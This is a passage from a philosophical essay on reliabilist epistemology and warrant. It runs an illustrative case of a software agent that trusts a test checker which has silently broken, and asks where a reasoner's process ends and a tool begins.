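Burge sees the challenge and tries to meet it. He argues that warrant requires reliability, but no perceptual state can be reliable in all conditions. On his view, the reliability that matters can't be accidental, so it must be connected to what makes the state the kind of state it is. Only reliability in the conditions that formed the state is connected to it in this way. He concludes that how the state performs in other conditions is irrelevant to warrant, so someone moved into a vat keeps their warrant.

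Graham finds that Burge's conclusion doesn't follow. One can agree that warrant requires reliability in normal conditions and add that the believer must also be in normal conditions. So Burge's argument gives the heroic reliabilist no reason to change their mind. It is a good reply to an internalist who thinks the vat case shows that reliability is irrelevant, since it explains how warrant could require reliability without requiring it in all conditions.

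In *Why Should Warrant Persist in Demon Worlds?*, Graham (2019) examines another argument that he finds in Burge's earlier work. Everyone agrees that a warranted belief can be false. Some false beliefs result from abnormal conditions, such as distorting mirrors. If beliefs can be warranted despite a few such errors, there seems to be no principled reason why they couldn't be warranted despite a great many, as in the vat.

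The heroic reliabilist can resist this in two ways. The first is to accept that warranted beliefs can be false when everything is normal, but deny that any error due to abnormal conditions is warranted. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, although the viewer's eyes are working as they should in ordinary light. The second is to say that a few errors of either kind are compatible with being right most of the time, but constant error isn't. Graham thinks the basic problem is that Burge's argument only removes an obstacle to saying that Vicki's beliefs are warranted, and doesn't identify anything good about them that remains in the vat.

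### Graham's functions and grades of warrant

Graham looks for this surviving good in what perception is for. He starts from the philosopher Larry Wright's account of functions. The heart pumps blood and also makes a rhythmic noise, but only pumping is its function, because pumping explains why hearts exist. A malformed heart that can't pump has the same function, since it exists partly because earlier hearts pumped blood. This kind of function, called an *etiological function*, is what a thing is for, as determined by the past effects that explain why it exists or persists.

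Natural selection is one source of such functions. If green beetles left more offspring than brown ones because green hid them better, the function of their colour is camouflage. Graham thinks a thing can also acquire a function within one lifetime. Trial and error preserves behaviour that works. A heart helps keep the body alive, and the body keeps repairing the heart, so the heart persists partly because it has pumped in the past.

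Normal operation and normal conditions can then be defined in terms of this history. A thing operates normally when it works the way it did when it acquired its function. Its normal conditions are those in which it acquired the function by working that way. It must have succeeded often enough in those conditions, since otherwise it wouldn't have acquired the function. The required success rate varies. A heart has to pump nearly all the time, whereas only one of millions of sperm has to fertilize an egg.

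Graham assumes that human perception has the function of reliably producing true beliefs, though he recognizes that this simplifies matters, since perception is many systems and some may lack that function. Given the assumption, he defines grades of warrant, each of which includes the one before:

1. A perceptual belief has grade one if the perceptual system, and the step from perceiving to believing, are working normally, and the system has the function of reliably forming true beliefs.
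2. It has grade two if, in addition, the believer is in normal conditions and the belief results from the system's working normally in them.
3. It has grade three if, in addition, the belief is true because it was formed by this normal route.

When Norma sees a dog in the park and believes a dog is there, her belief has grade three. If she believes that the Müller-Lyer lines are unequal, her belief has only grade two, because it is false. Vicki's beliefs have only grade one. Suppose the computer shows her a dog while a real dog happens to be asleep beside her vat. Her belief that a dog is nearby is true, but it still has only grade one, because the real dog did not cause it.

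Someone with a secret brain implant that gave them accurate beliefs about the temperature wouldn't even have grade one. The implant may have a function for its maker, but at first it has none for the person who carries it.

Graham also describes two higher grades. Grade four requires that the believer wouldn't easily have formed a false belief in this way. Henrietta's belief about the one real barn among many fakes would fail that test. Grade five requires that there be no possible world in which the believer forms a false belief in this way. Graham mentions the higher grades as possibilities but commits himself only to the first two.

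### Whether Graham meets the challenge

Graham answers the explanatory challenge by arguing that warrant persists in the vat because normal functioning does. A mechanic can raise a car on a lift and find that everything works, though the car can't go anywhere while it is up there. A surgeon could keep a heart beating normally in a dish. Vicki's perception likewise functions normally in the vat, though it can't serve its purpose there.

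The heroic reliabilist will ask why normal functioning should count as a grade of warrant. Graham gives four reasons, each of which he says is stronger than the last. First, normal functioning is part of how perception reaches the truth. Second, this is no accident, since normal functioning helps to explain why perception succeeds. Third, what counts as functioning normally is defined by how perception worked when it was reliably producing true beliefs. Fourth, because perception has a function, there is a standard for how it should operate, which Vicki's perception meets. Graham takes this to be an epistemic standard because the function is to produce true beliefs reliably.

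The first reason doesn't achieve much, because part of a route can be useless without the rest, as half a bridge is. The last two reasons are much better, as the banknotes show. A genuine Scottish note differs from a forgery even in New Jersey, where neither can be spent. It is genuine because of how it came to exist, and what counts as a genuine note depends on a system in which such notes can be spent. Grade one is like being genuine, and grade two is like being genuine in a place where people accept the note. Graham has therefore found a property that Vicki's beliefs already have in the vat, and that a guess or a wish wouldn't have anywhere. He is not claiming that her beliefs are worth something in the vat because they would be worth something elsewhere.

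But a heroic reliabilist can accept all of this and still say that "justified" should be kept for beliefs formed in ways that are reliable in the believer's actual circumstances. Graham's answer to Madison's question about value is also incomplete. Grade two is valuable because it makes beliefs likely to be true, and grade one is valuable as part of grade two. Grade one also indicates how well Vicki would do if someone let her out of the vat, but it doesn't help her reach the truth while she is in it.

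Graham's account clearly improves on Goldman's weak and strong justification. Goldman defined weak justification so that only unreliably formed beliefs could have it, which meant that Vicki's and Norma's beliefs had neither kind in common. Graham's grades are cumulative, so Norma's beliefs have all the justification that Vicki's have, and more. But internalists say that Vicki's beliefs are *just as* justified as Norma's. Graham has to deny that or say that the intuition is only about grade one.

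He also disagrees with internalists about creatures whose perception was never reliable. Evolution favours useful perception, which needn't be accurate. A duplicate of Norma's perceptual system could have evolved in a place where it was useful but mostly wrong, and its owner's beliefs would have no grade of warrant, however sensible they seemed from the inside. Graham accepts this and calls it the truth in heroism. If our own world turned out to have been a demon world all along, our perceptual beliefs would never have been warranted either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Michael Bergmann, who defends a similar theory, makes the same concession.

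History also matters because perception gets its function from its past. Swampman is an imaginary exact copy of a living person, created by chance when lightning strikes. On this view, his perception has no function at first and gives him no warrant, although he sees everything that the original person would see. Graham replies that Swampman can quickly acquire functions through learning and by keeping himself alive, but his beliefs are still unwarranted until he does. Anyone who thinks that Vicki's beliefs are justified because she responds so well to her experience has as much reason to think that Swampman's first beliefs are justified.

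### Faculties and tools

Burge and Graham built their theories for faculties, whose normal conditions come from a long history of use by the creatures that have them. The agent's own reasoning may have such a history, and on the night of the fault it worked as it always had. A test checker, by contrast, has a designer, a specification, a track record and a place where someone installed it, and these may imply different normal circumstances. It is also unclear whether the checker is part of the process that forms the agent's belief or only part of the surroundings. Burge comes closest to this case in a note suggesting that a new method of inductive reasoning may have to be reliable in conditions relevant to those in which it was discovered. The agent's practice of trusting its checker is more like such a method than like eyesight.

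## Whether a tool's failure counts as a fault in the reasoner's own process

If the checker is outside the agent's process of forming beliefs, that process worked as it always had, and the agent was unlucky in its surroundings. If the checker is part of the process, the process has malfunctioned. On Graham's account, the belief may then lack even the lowest grade of warrant, which requires normal functioning.

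Whether the checker counts as part of the reasoner's process affects how we measure reliability. The process must be the same in every case we count, but its surroundings can vary. If the broken checker is part of the process, it is broken in every case, so 70% of the beliefs are true. If it is part of the surroundings, we can count the beliefs of every agent whose checker has an equally good record. Nearly all of those checkers work, so about 97.8% of the beliefs are true on the figures used earlier.

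### Goldberg on relying on other people

Sanford Goldberg argues in *Relying on Others* (2010) that when someone believes what another person tells them, the process that forms the belief includes the speaker's testimony and the thinking that produced it. He rejects the traditional reliabilist assumption that this process takes place entirely in the believer's own mind.

In *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others*, Gerken (2012) illustrates the dispute with two hearers. One learns something true from a competent and sincere speaker. The other hears it from a speaker who is trying to mislead but accidentally tells the truth. Both sides agree that only the first hearer gains knowledge. Goldberg thinks the second hearer's belief is also unjustified, because the speaker's unreliable thinking is part of the process that produced it. A traditional reliabilist can say the belief is justified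 but true only by luck, like a correct belief from a stopped clock.

Goldberg argues from an analogy with memory. A belief formed by wishful thinking is still unjustified even if the person remembers it perfectly, because remembering a belief can't make up for forming it badly. So we have to assess how the person formed the belief as well as how they remembered it. Goldberg thinks testimony works the same way, since a belief based on testimony is only as reliable as the testimony.

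Gerken doubts the analogy because the person who remembers a piece of wishful thinking did the wishful thinking herself, whereas the deceived hearer did nothing unreliable. The principle may also cover too much. Perceptual beliefs depend on earlier stages of processing in the brain, which can be more or less reliable, so perception would count as depending on its inputs too. But Goldberg wants to contrast testimony with perception. Internalists would reject even the claim about memory, as Feldman and Conee did when they defended Sally's belief about broccoli.

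In what Gerken considers Goldberg's best case, a usually reliable speaker with no intent to deceive glances at a familiar object that is slightly obscured, some way off and in poor light. She correctly tells a hearer what it is, but her glance wasn't quite good enough to give her knowledge, and the hearer doesn't gain knowledge either. Goldberg thinks no lucky accident explains this, so the hearer must lack justification. Gerken replies that a weakness the hearer can't detect in the source might prevent knowledge without affecting justification, just as deceit might.

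An example from the philosopher Frederick Schmitt is closer to the checker case. A doctor seems to test a patient thoroughly for strep throat and says the patient certainly has it, but is only guessing. Schmitt thinks the patient's belief is as justified as it would be after a real test. Goldberg suspects this verdict rests only on the patient's inability to tell the difference. But Gerken points out that believing doctors about medical matters is generally reliable, so a reliabilist can agree with Schmitt without appealing to how things seem to the patient. A reliabilist could defend the agent's belief the same way, using the 97.8% figure.

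### Why Goldberg treats instruments differently

Goldberg (2012), in *Epistemic extendedness, testimony, and the epistemology of instrument-based belief*, denies that his principle makes the checker part of the agent's process, even though the checker's passes are inputs to the agent's beliefs. He says a crucial assumption behind his argument about testimony doesn't hold for mere mechanisms such as clocks.

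Michaelian (2014), in *JFGI*, divides Goldberg's argument into two steps. The first is that a speaker is an epistemic subject, who can be rational or irrational, responsible or irresponsible, whereas an instrument can only be reliable or unreliable. The second is that this difference determines where a process ends. Many parts of a belief's long causal history carry information, so we need some way to decide which parts to assess. Goldberg proposes assessing only what happens in epistemic subjects.

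Michaelian rejects both steps. We do hold instruments to a standard, since a thermometer that is usually off by ten degrees is a bad one, though we don't also expect it to be responsible. He also thinks that what counts as part of a process should depend on how the process works, rather than on whether we are prepared to judge its parts. One alternative is to include whatever processes information and exclude whatever only carries it. A tree's rings carry information about its age, while a device that calculates the age from them processes that information. By this test, the checker is part of the agent's process.

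Another alternative, from the philosopher Orestis Palermos, is to count a tool as part of the reasoner's process if the tool and its user continuously affect each other. An agent meets this condition when it edits a program, submits it to a working checker and edits it again in response to the result. Once the checker passes everything, the agent's edits no longer affect the result. The fault might then remove the checker from the agent's process, in which case the failure would not count against the process because it was so complete.

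Michaelian compares asking someone who has just come indoors how hot it is with reading a thermometer through the window. He thinks that in both cases, whether the resulting belief is justified depends on how reliable the source is. The checker example supports treating people and tools alike. Suppose a human tester starts approving every program without looking. On Goldberg's view, the agent's beliefs are unjustified if they come from the tester but may be justified if they come from the broken checker. Yet in both cases, 700 of every 1,000 approved programs are correct and the agent has noticed nothing wrong.

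Michaelian concludes only that a tool's operation is part of its user's process if a speaker's thinking is part of the hearer's. Someone who agrees with Gerken about testimony can therefore leave both out.

Michaelian discusses Temp, who reads the temperature from a thermometer that shows random numbers. A hidden helper keeps adjusting the room to match the reading, so Temp's beliefs are all true. Michaelian says the process is unreliable once we include the thermometer, which would explain why something seems wrong with Temp's beliefs. But including the thermometer doesn't make any of those beliefs false, so the process is unreliable only if we hold the broken thermometer fixed and also count cases in which the helper is absent. We therefore have to decide which surroundings to count, as well as what belongs to the process.

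Goldberg's later paper *Epistemically engineered environments* gives instruments a larger role. It argues that people who use instruments depend on social practices that entitle them to expect certain things of designers and manufacturers. Whether a belief from an unreliable instrument is justified depends on whether the failure reflects an unmet expectation of this kind. If people are also entitled to expect others to maintain clocks, a stopped clock can defeat the justification of someone who reads it.

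This view distinguishes between causes of the checker's failure that look the same to the agent. The agent's belief may be unjustified if the checker broke because an engineer skipped required maintenance, but may still be justified if it broke through a freak event that nobody was supposed to prevent. The agent's justification then depends on whether the engineer did their job, which is odd because the checker's passes are equally worthless either way.

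Goldberg considers the objection that such beliefs are justified only in a subjective sense. He replies that this objection is hard to defend without implying that all false beliefs are unjustified. Engel's definitions avoid that implication because they can count false beliefs from a working checker's occasional mistakes as justified without also counting beliefs from the broken checker.

### Where an AI model falls

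Suppose the agent replaces its checker with a language model that reads each program and explains why it passes or fails. The model has the same success rates as the old checker until an update makes it approve every program, still with plausible explanations. On Goldberg's original view, the agent's own process has gone wrong if the model is an informant, but not if it is only an instrument.

*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) distinguishes instruments from informants by how people treat them. We check whether a thermometer is calibrated, not whether it is honest. We challenge informants, accept their retractions and may get frustrated at evasive answers. By this test, an AI model is an informant if its users treat it as one. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarizes a similar view from the philosopher Billy Wheeler, who connects testimony with social trust. On his view,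 robots may in effect become sources of testimony if people come to regard them as honest or deceitful.

But how we treat a thing can't settle what it is, since people also plead with printers. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that language models have no internal mechanisms for forming, holding or revising beliefs, which suggests that they are instruments. If so, a software agent built on such a model has no beliefs either, and we could ask only about its users' beliefs. However, Goldberg's criterion also concerns rationality, and we can assess a model, but not a thermometer, on the reasons it gives for approving a program and on whether it changes its verdict when a test contradicts it.

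Other philosophers propose categories in between. Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, discuss "quasi-testimony", which machines can give under some conditions even though they differ from human speakers. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, calls beliefs from conversational AI "technology-based" and argues that they are based on neither testimony nor instruments.

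Computational reliabilism avoids this classification. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes it as an extension of Goldman's theory to beliefs that people form by relying on computational processes. Users justify these beliefs by identifying indicators of reliability, such as the system's proper use of relevant scientific knowledge. Many of these indicators could survive a silent failure, so the theory's defenders have to specify whether the indicators or the reliability itself justifies the belief. But the theory can treat the language model and the old checker alike, which seems right because they pass the same programs.

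### Sharing credit with an instrument

Sosa's essay *Knowledge: Instrumental and Testimonial* (2006) also treats instruments and informants similarly, explaining the justification each provides in terms of reliability. Critics object that testimony must offer more than reliability, because we can take attitudes towards people that make no sense towards instruments.

On Sosa's theory, someone knows something when their belief is true because of competence. *Sosa's Virtue Epistemology* quotes him as saying that, for testimony, this competence can be social and "only partially seated in that individual believer". Partial credit is enough for knowledge. If the same is true of instruments, the agent can share credit for its true beliefs with a working checker and the people who built it.

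When a believer uses a tool, her own skill can explain little of the result. Michaelian reports an example from the philosopher Krist Vaesen, in which a baggage inspector called Sissi finds a bomb with her airport's new scanner. She would have missed it with the old one, so the new scanner explains her success better than her skill does. The same reasoning should apply to failures. If the new scanner broke silently and Sissi missed a bomb, the scanner would explain most of the failure, and her skill might be as good as ever.

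The agent with the broken checker gets no shared credit for the 700 correct programs, because the checker didn't help it identify them. In a review of Sosa's later book *Knowing Full Well*, Morton (2011) describes someone who opens a dam by pulling the only lever in a control room. They have achieved this even if they could easily have gone to another dam, where the same lever was disconnected. Sosa would similarly allow that an agent with a working checker has knowledge even if it is surrounded by broken ones, whereas Engel denies that Henrietta knows she is looking at a barn. But the agent in our example is like someone who pulls a disconnected lever just as the dam happens to open, and so didn't open it.

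The belief is therefore not apt on Sosa's theory. Whether it is adroit, meaning that it comes from competence, depends on where the competence lies. The agent did its own part as competently as ever, but the agent and its checker together are no longer competent to identify correct programs.

Michaelian thinks it is a mistake to share credit with machines. Credit seems to require agency, and instruments can't make plans or take responsibility. He sees no need to treat a person and a tool as one larger agent, since the person already supplies the agency. But if we credit only people, we have to say how much a person must contribute, and he finds no principled answer, so he prefers to ask only how reliable the whole process is.

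### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and always carries a notebook in which he writes what he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, while other people would recall it. Clark and Chalmers argue that if something outside the head does a job that we would call cognitive if it were done inside the head, it is part of the person's cognition. They also argue, more controversially, that Otto believes the museum is at that address even before he looks it up.

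Suppose someone secretly changes the address in Otto's notebook, imitating his handwriting perfectly. If the notebook is just a tool, the forger has misled Otto while his mind worked as usual, but if it is part of his memory, the forger has tampered with that memory.

The second description doesn't settle whether Otto's belief is justified, though it sounds worse for him. If a surgeon altered an ordinary person's memory of the address overnight, internalists would say that the person is justified in believing what she seems to remember. Goldman's reliabilism implies that she isn't, because memory only passes on the justification that a belief already had, and she never formed this belief in a reliable way. Internalists and reliabilists would disagree about Otto for the same reasons.

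Michaelian adds that a realistic Otto wouldn't accept every entry automatically. He would watch for signs of tampering in his notebook, much as people monitor their own memories for mistakes. A perfect forgery leaves no such signs, so his monitoring could work well and still miss it.

The checker is also less like a memory than the notebook is. Otto accepted the original address when he wrote it down, but the checker gives the agent information it has never considered, which makes the checker more like an extra sense. So even if the notebook stores Otto's beliefs, it doesn't follow that the checker stores the agent's, although the checker could still be part of how the agent forms them.

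### The generality problem

Even if we agree on what belongs to the process, we still have to decide how broadly to describe it. Suppose the checker has issued 1,000 pass reports, the last 50 after the fault. About 930 of the first 950 programs are correct, and so are 35 of the last 50, for a total of about 965.

| Description of the agent's latest process | Share of true beliefs |
|---|---|
| Trusting a checker with a record like this one's | 97.8% |
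| Trusting this checker | 96.5% |
| Trusting this checker since the fault | 70% |
| Trusting this checker about this program | 100% or 0% |

All four descriptions are accurate. If justification requires 95% reliability, the first two make the latest belief justified and the third makes it unjustified. The last makes every true belief justified and every false one unjustified, so requiring reliability adds nothing beyond requiring truth.

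The broad description "trusting this checker" has a strange consequence. As the broken checker keeps passing programs, its overall success rate falls, dropping below 95% at about the 109th pass since the fault. The agent's beliefs would become unjustified at that point, although the checker had been equally useless for the previous 108 passes. If it had issued ten times as many good reports before it broke, the drop below 95% would take about ten times as long. The narrower description "since the fault" avoids this, but we need a reason for choosing it other than that it gives the verdict we want.

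The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways to choose how to describe a belief-forming process. One is to mention only what plays a causal role in the believer's psychology, which excludes irrelevant descriptions such as "forming a perceptual belief while wearing green socks". Jack Lyons develops this approach by describing a process in terms of the mind's information-processing procedures and the psychological variables that affect them. On this approach, "since the fault" is irrelevant too, because the agent reads and interprets a pass from the checker exactly as before, so the checker is outside the process. Michaelian could apply the same method to the agent and checker together, and the fault would then be highly relevant because it changes how they process information.

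Another approach uses the descriptions people naturally give. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people tend to name things at a middle level, saying "dog" rather than "animal" or "labrador". In one of her studies, at least 530 of 540 responses used the same middle-level word for an object. Erik Olsson suggests that people name ways of forming beliefs at a middle level too. When Martin Jönsson showed people clips of characters reaching conclusions, they largely agreed on which verbs described how the characters did it. Their estimates of how reliable these processes were also correlated with their judgements about whether the beliefs were justified.

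People would probably say that the agent "tested the program", which doesn't mention the fault. But someone who knew about the fault might say that the agent "trusted a broken checker". We can't tell from Jönsson's results which description people would choose, or whether learning about the fault would change their choice.

Juan Comesaña replies that the problem arises for evidentialism as well as reliabilism. Evidentialists also have to say what a belief is based on, and he thinks they will face similar choices. Engel faced such a choice about brief and rare faults, even though he assesses the believer's reason rather than a type of process.

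### Leplin's intentional methods

Jarrett Leplin proposes to count only the method that the believer uses intentionally, though not necessarily consciously. We identify this method by asking what the believer would do if circumstances changed. *Three Questions about Leplin's Reliabilism* (Christensen 2007) discusses Leplin's example of Sam, who learns from a tattered white copy of *Mastering the Art of French Cooking* that he should peel asparagus before cooking it. Sam's method is trusting *Mastering the Art of French Cooking*, because he would trust another copy of it but not just any book or any tattered white cookbook.

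The agent's method is something like "trusting this checker while there is no sign of trouble". The agent would have trusted the checker before the fault too, so the fault shouldn't appear in the description of what it was doing, as it does in "trusting this checker since the fault". The agent would also stop trusting the checker if it learned that the checker passed everything, which rules out "trusting whatever this checker reports, working or not".

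Christensen doubts that the test always works so well. He recognizes his wife's face very reliably, but new students' faces much less so. Since he is willing to form beliefs in both ways, the test seems to treat them as one method, so his mistakes with students would threaten his justified belief that his wife is in the room. Similarly, someone might be willing to consult either an encyclopedia or a Ouija board, but it would be absurd to assess what they learned from the encyclopedia by how often the Ouija board was right. An agent willing to use any checker, good or bad, would raise the same difficulty. Christensen allows that a fuller account of intentional use might help.

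Christensen also questions Leplin's definition of a reliable method as one that would never produce or sustain false beliefs in normal conditions. Even a carefully fact-checked encyclopedia written by experts contains occasional mistakes. The working checker also fails this standard, because it passes a few faulty programs. Leplin could say that conditions are normal only when the source is right, but then a Ouija board would be infallible in the conditions its user takes for granted. If Leplin adds that these conditions must typically hold, Christensen thinks reliability may become a matter of statistics again.

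Christensen's remaining question concerns Leplin's distinction between a justified belief and a person who is justified in holding it. For Leplin, a belief is justified when a reliable method produced or sustains it, and the person needs good reason to think that the belief is justified. Someone with good reason to trust an unreliable book can therefore be justified even though their belief isn't. This resembles Engel's verdict on the checker.

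But a reason to trust a method isn't always a reason to trust its latest result. In Christensen's example, Howell reasonably trusts the *New York Times* and believes its report that it was sunny in a West Virginia town on a certain day. He goes on believing the report even after learning that the reporter invented the details. He may still have good reason to think that trusting the newspaper is a reliable method, but he has no good reason to believe this report. Similarly, if the agent learned that its checker had skipped one program, it could reasonably go on trusting the checker in general, but that wouldn't justify accepting that program.

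### What the boundary changes for each position

| Position | If the checker is outside the process | If the checker is inside the process |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoner is justified but the belief is not (Bach and Engel) | A process reliabilist may have to call the belief justified too | The belief is unjustified if we describe the process as it is since the fault |
| The belief is justified too (internalists) | The belief is justified | The belief is still justified, unless the checker is also part of the agent's mind |
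| The reasoner is only excused (Littlejohn and Williamson) | The belief is unjustified and the agent has an excuse | The belief is unjustified, but the agent may have an exemption instead |
| Reliability in normal circumstances counts (Burge and Graham) | The belief may keep the lowest grade of warrant | The belief may lose even that grade |

Engel's later definitions give the same verdict in both columns because they concern the agent's reason and what it indicates. An advantage of abandoning process reliabilism is that he doesn't have to decide where the agent ends and the checker begins.

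This question matters to internalists only if the checker is part of the agent's mind, and being part of the agent's reasoning process isn't enough for that. If it is part of the mind, the copy with the working checker and the copy with the broken one aren't mental duplicates, so an internalist could treat them differently. An internalist who counts only what a thinker can discover by reflection would still have no reason to treat them differently, because neither copy can discover that way whether its checker works.

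Littlejohn holds that an agent is excused only if its rational capacities are intact and it has used them well. If the checker were one of those capacities, its fault would have damaged them, and the agent would be closer to someone who has been brainwashed. That seems unfair to an agent that weighed its information well, so Littlejohn has a reason to treat the checker as external to the agent.

Graham could assess both the agent's own reasoning and the larger system of agent and checker. The reasoning could be functioning normally while the larger system isn't, just as a heart may work normally when a blocked artery impairs the circulation. Graham would then have to say which system's functioning matters for warrant.

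These choices are harder when the tool is tightly integrated. Suppose that, before the fault, the engineers had moved the checker's code from a separate server into the agent's own program, so that the agent simply found itself judging a program to be correct. The fault would still have produced the same judgements about the same programs. It is hard to see why this move alone should make a justified belief unjustified, or the reverse.

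Integration does affect how we should assess and repair the agent. An agent that chose its checker, set it up and decides when to accept its results has exercised its own competence in ways that an agent with a built-in checker hasn't. The first agent can also identify which of its conclusions came from the checker and withdraw them when it learns of the fault. An agent whose built-in checker leaves no record may be unable to separate those conclusions from its others, and the engineers would then have to treat its judgement of programs as defective.

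## How to specify normal circumstances for a tool

No tool is reliable in all circumstances, so anyone who says how reliable a tool is must also say in which ones. A bathroom scale that is accurate for people, for example, is useless for lorries. To specify normal circumstances for a faculty such as eyesight, Burge and Graham look to the history that formed it, but a tool also has a maker and users.

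There are at least five rules for deciding which circumstances are normal for a tool:

1. They are the circumstances that hold in most uses of the tool during a stated period.
2. They are the circumstances in which the tool earned its place, meaning those in which its results led people to adopt or keep it.
3. They are the operating conditions that the maker states, with the tool in the condition the maker intended and its last calibration recent enough by the maker's schedule.
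4. They are the circumstances that users justifiably expect, given their evidence.
5. They are the circumstances that need no special explanation when they occur.

### Frequency, history, design and expectation

Like process reliabilism, the frequency rule requires us to choose a period. Suppose the checker worked for three years before it broke and handles the same number of programs every day. The fault will remain abnormal for three years after the break if we count the checker's whole life, but will become normal on the sixteenth day of the fault if we count only the last 30 days. We also have to decide whether to count other copies of the same checker, which may all be working.

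The historical rule adapts the theory of functions in Graham's *Warrant, functions, history*. Graham adds to Wright's account the requirement that the effect that explains why a thing persists must also benefit the system it belongs to. Clay crystals can dam a stream, and the dam collects sediment that forms more crystals, so the crystals persist because they build dams. But the dams don't benefit the crystals, so building them is not the crystals' function.

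The historical rule supports trusting a tool only if people kept it because it was accurate. If engineers kept a checker because it was fast, or because its approvals pleased their managers, it may never have been accurate.

The maker's rule relies on conscious design. Graham (2023) explains in *Proper Functionalism and the Organizational Theory of Functions* that such design sets a standard for how a thing is supposed to work. A broken coffee maker is still supposed to make coffee. This rule is the easiest to apply, because a manual can state what a sound unit is like and where to use it. But the maker may be mistaken, or may have stated narrow conditions to avoid blame or broad ones to increase sales. Some tools also have no manual.

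The users' rule resembles Goldman's abandoned theory of normal worlds, which relied on people's general beliefs. Graham objects, among other things, that Goldman's theory seems too subjective, since it might imply that animals would know nothing if humans had never existed. This objection matters less for tools, which exist because people want to use them. Requiring users' expectations to be justified also excludes the witches that worried Pollock and Cruz. However, that requirement makes the rule circular as an explanation of justification. The rule can still guide someone who already knows how to tell good evidence from bad.

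### Errors that need a special explanation

The last rule comes from the philosopher Martin Smith's *Justification, Normalcy and Evidential Probability*. Smith thinks a belief is justified only if the believer's evidence makes it *normally* true, which philosophers call "normic support". He rejects the common view that it is enough for the belief to be sufficiently likely on that evidence. He also thinks this kind of normality cannot be reduced to statistical frequency.

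The difference is clearest in a lottery. A ticket may have only one chance in a million of winning, but if it wins, nobody needs to explain why that ticket won and not another. But if you seem to see a dog and there is no dog, something must have gone wrong. *Justification and Explanatory Normalcy* (2013) gives hallucination and trickery as possible explanations. So on Smith's view you can be justified in believing that there is a dog, but not that your ticket will lose, even if the belief about the ticket is more likely to be true. Littlejohn and Dutant (2020), in *Justification, Knowledge, and Normality*, count it in the view's favour that it separates lottery beliefs from ordinary beliefs based on perception or testimony.

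For a tool, this means that the cause of its errors matters as well as their number. Two checkers might both pass 5% of faulty programs. One tries each program on a few random inputs, so a faulty program passes whenever those inputs happen to miss the fault. Such an error needs no special explanation, just as a lottery win needs none. The other runs a complete set of tests and errs only when its memory is corrupted. Its errors do need a special explanation, so only its passes have normic support. But anyone deciding which programs to release could use either checker, because 97.9% of the programs each one passes are correct.

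Even the second checker raises a problem. If it would be abnormal for any given one of the 701 programs it passed to be faulty, it would also be abnormal for at least one of them to be faulty. The agent would then be justified in believing that all 701 are correct, though its own figures imply that about 15 are not. Smith could reply that knowing these figures makes a few errors normal. But then an error about any particular program is normal too, so the agent would lose its justification for believing of each program that it is correct.

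### Degrees of abnormality

Goodman and Salow (2022) treat normality as a matter of degree in *Epistemology Normalized*. Their theory is about knowledge, and their main example is a cheap digital scale. Bjorn steps on the scale, and it reads 175.4 pounds. The larger the scale's error, the less normal the situation. Some situations are only slightly less normal than others, and some are "sufficiently" less normal for Bjorn to rule them out.

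On one of the rules Goodman and Salow consider, Bjorn can exclude only situations that are sufficiently less normal than his actual one. In one version of the example, a situation is sufficiently less normal than another if the scale's error is at least one pound larger. If the scale is exactly right, he knows his weight to within a pound of the reading; if it is two pounds out, to within three; and if a silent fault has put it 30 pounds out, only to within 31. His knowledge shrinks gradually as the fault grows, so the rule doesn't need a sharp line between normal and abnormal.

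The theory also implies that someone whose scale works can know it isn't wildly wrong, even though someone whose scale is wildly wrong can't know that it is. Goodman and Salow contrast this with a simple theory on which people know whatever is true in all situations close to their own. Because closeness is symmetric, the simple theory implies that if a person with a broken scale can't rule out that it works, a person with a working scale can't rule out that it is broken.

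The same reasoning applies to the checker. When it passes a program, the most normal possibility is that the checker works and the program is correct. If that is the case, the agent can rule out that the checker is broken and the program faulty. But once the checker passes every program, a pass for a faulty program is no less normal than a pass for a correct one. The agent then can't rule out that the program is faulty, so the agent doesn't know that it is correct, even when it is.

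Goodman and Salow mostly leave comparative normality undefined and say that readers may substitute "plausible" for "normal". But their *Knowledge from Probability* (2021) analyses it in terms of probability. On that analysis, the last rule is closer to the frequency rule than Smith would allow.

### Six test cases

We can compare the rules on six cases. In the first four, the checker passes everything. In the first it broke after years of good service, in the second it was broken from its first day, in the third someone has tampered with it, and in the fourth it is an evaluator that was already faulty while a model was learning to rely on it. In the fifth case, users know that the checker has frequent outages. It passes everything one day in five, with no sign of which day, and today is one of those days. In the sixth, the checker works exactly as its maker built it, but the programs have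 changed and it now passes half of the faulty ones.

The table shows whether the agent's belief that a passed program is correct is justified. For the first four rules, it assumes that a source justifies a belief if it would be at least 95% reliable in normal circumstances, even if the present circumstances are abnormal. For the last rule, it assumes that the belief is justified if an error would need a special explanation, and that the working checker's rare errors would need one. The table treats the checker as part of the agent's surroundings and leaves out any separate defeaters the agent may have.

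| Case | Most frequent | Where it earned its place | Maker's conditions | Users' expectations | No special explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks after years of good service | Yes, at first | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Broken from its first day | No, unless other copies count | Only if earlier copies worked | Yes, if the design works | Yes, if users had good evidence for it | Yes, if the agent had good evidence for it |
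| Frequent known outages | Yes | Yes | Only if the maker's conditions exclude outages | No | No |
| Works as built, but inputs have changed | Yes, at first | Yes | Only if the new inputs are outside the stated range | Yes, until users should expect them | Yes, until such errors become routine |
| Someone has tampered with it | Yes, at first | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluator already faulty during training | No | No | Yes, if the design works | Depends on who the users are | Depends on the model's evidence |

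All five rules give the same verdict when the checker breaks after years of good service. People who think reliability in normal circumstances is enough for justification can therefore judge that case without settling what counts as normal, at least soon after the fault. The same goes for tampering, though tampering is more dangerous in practice. Someone who has altered the checker can choose which programs to submit, so the share of correct programs among the ones it passes could fall to zero.

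Known outages are a serious problem for the frequency and historical rules. Over time, about 90.5% of the programs this checker passes are correct, which is below the 95% threshold, and its users know about the outages. Yet both rules treat the outages as abnormal, because the checker works on most days and came to be used because of its performance on those days. We could instead average over good and bad days, but then we would be measuring the tool's ordinary reliability and no longer giving normal circumstances any special weight.

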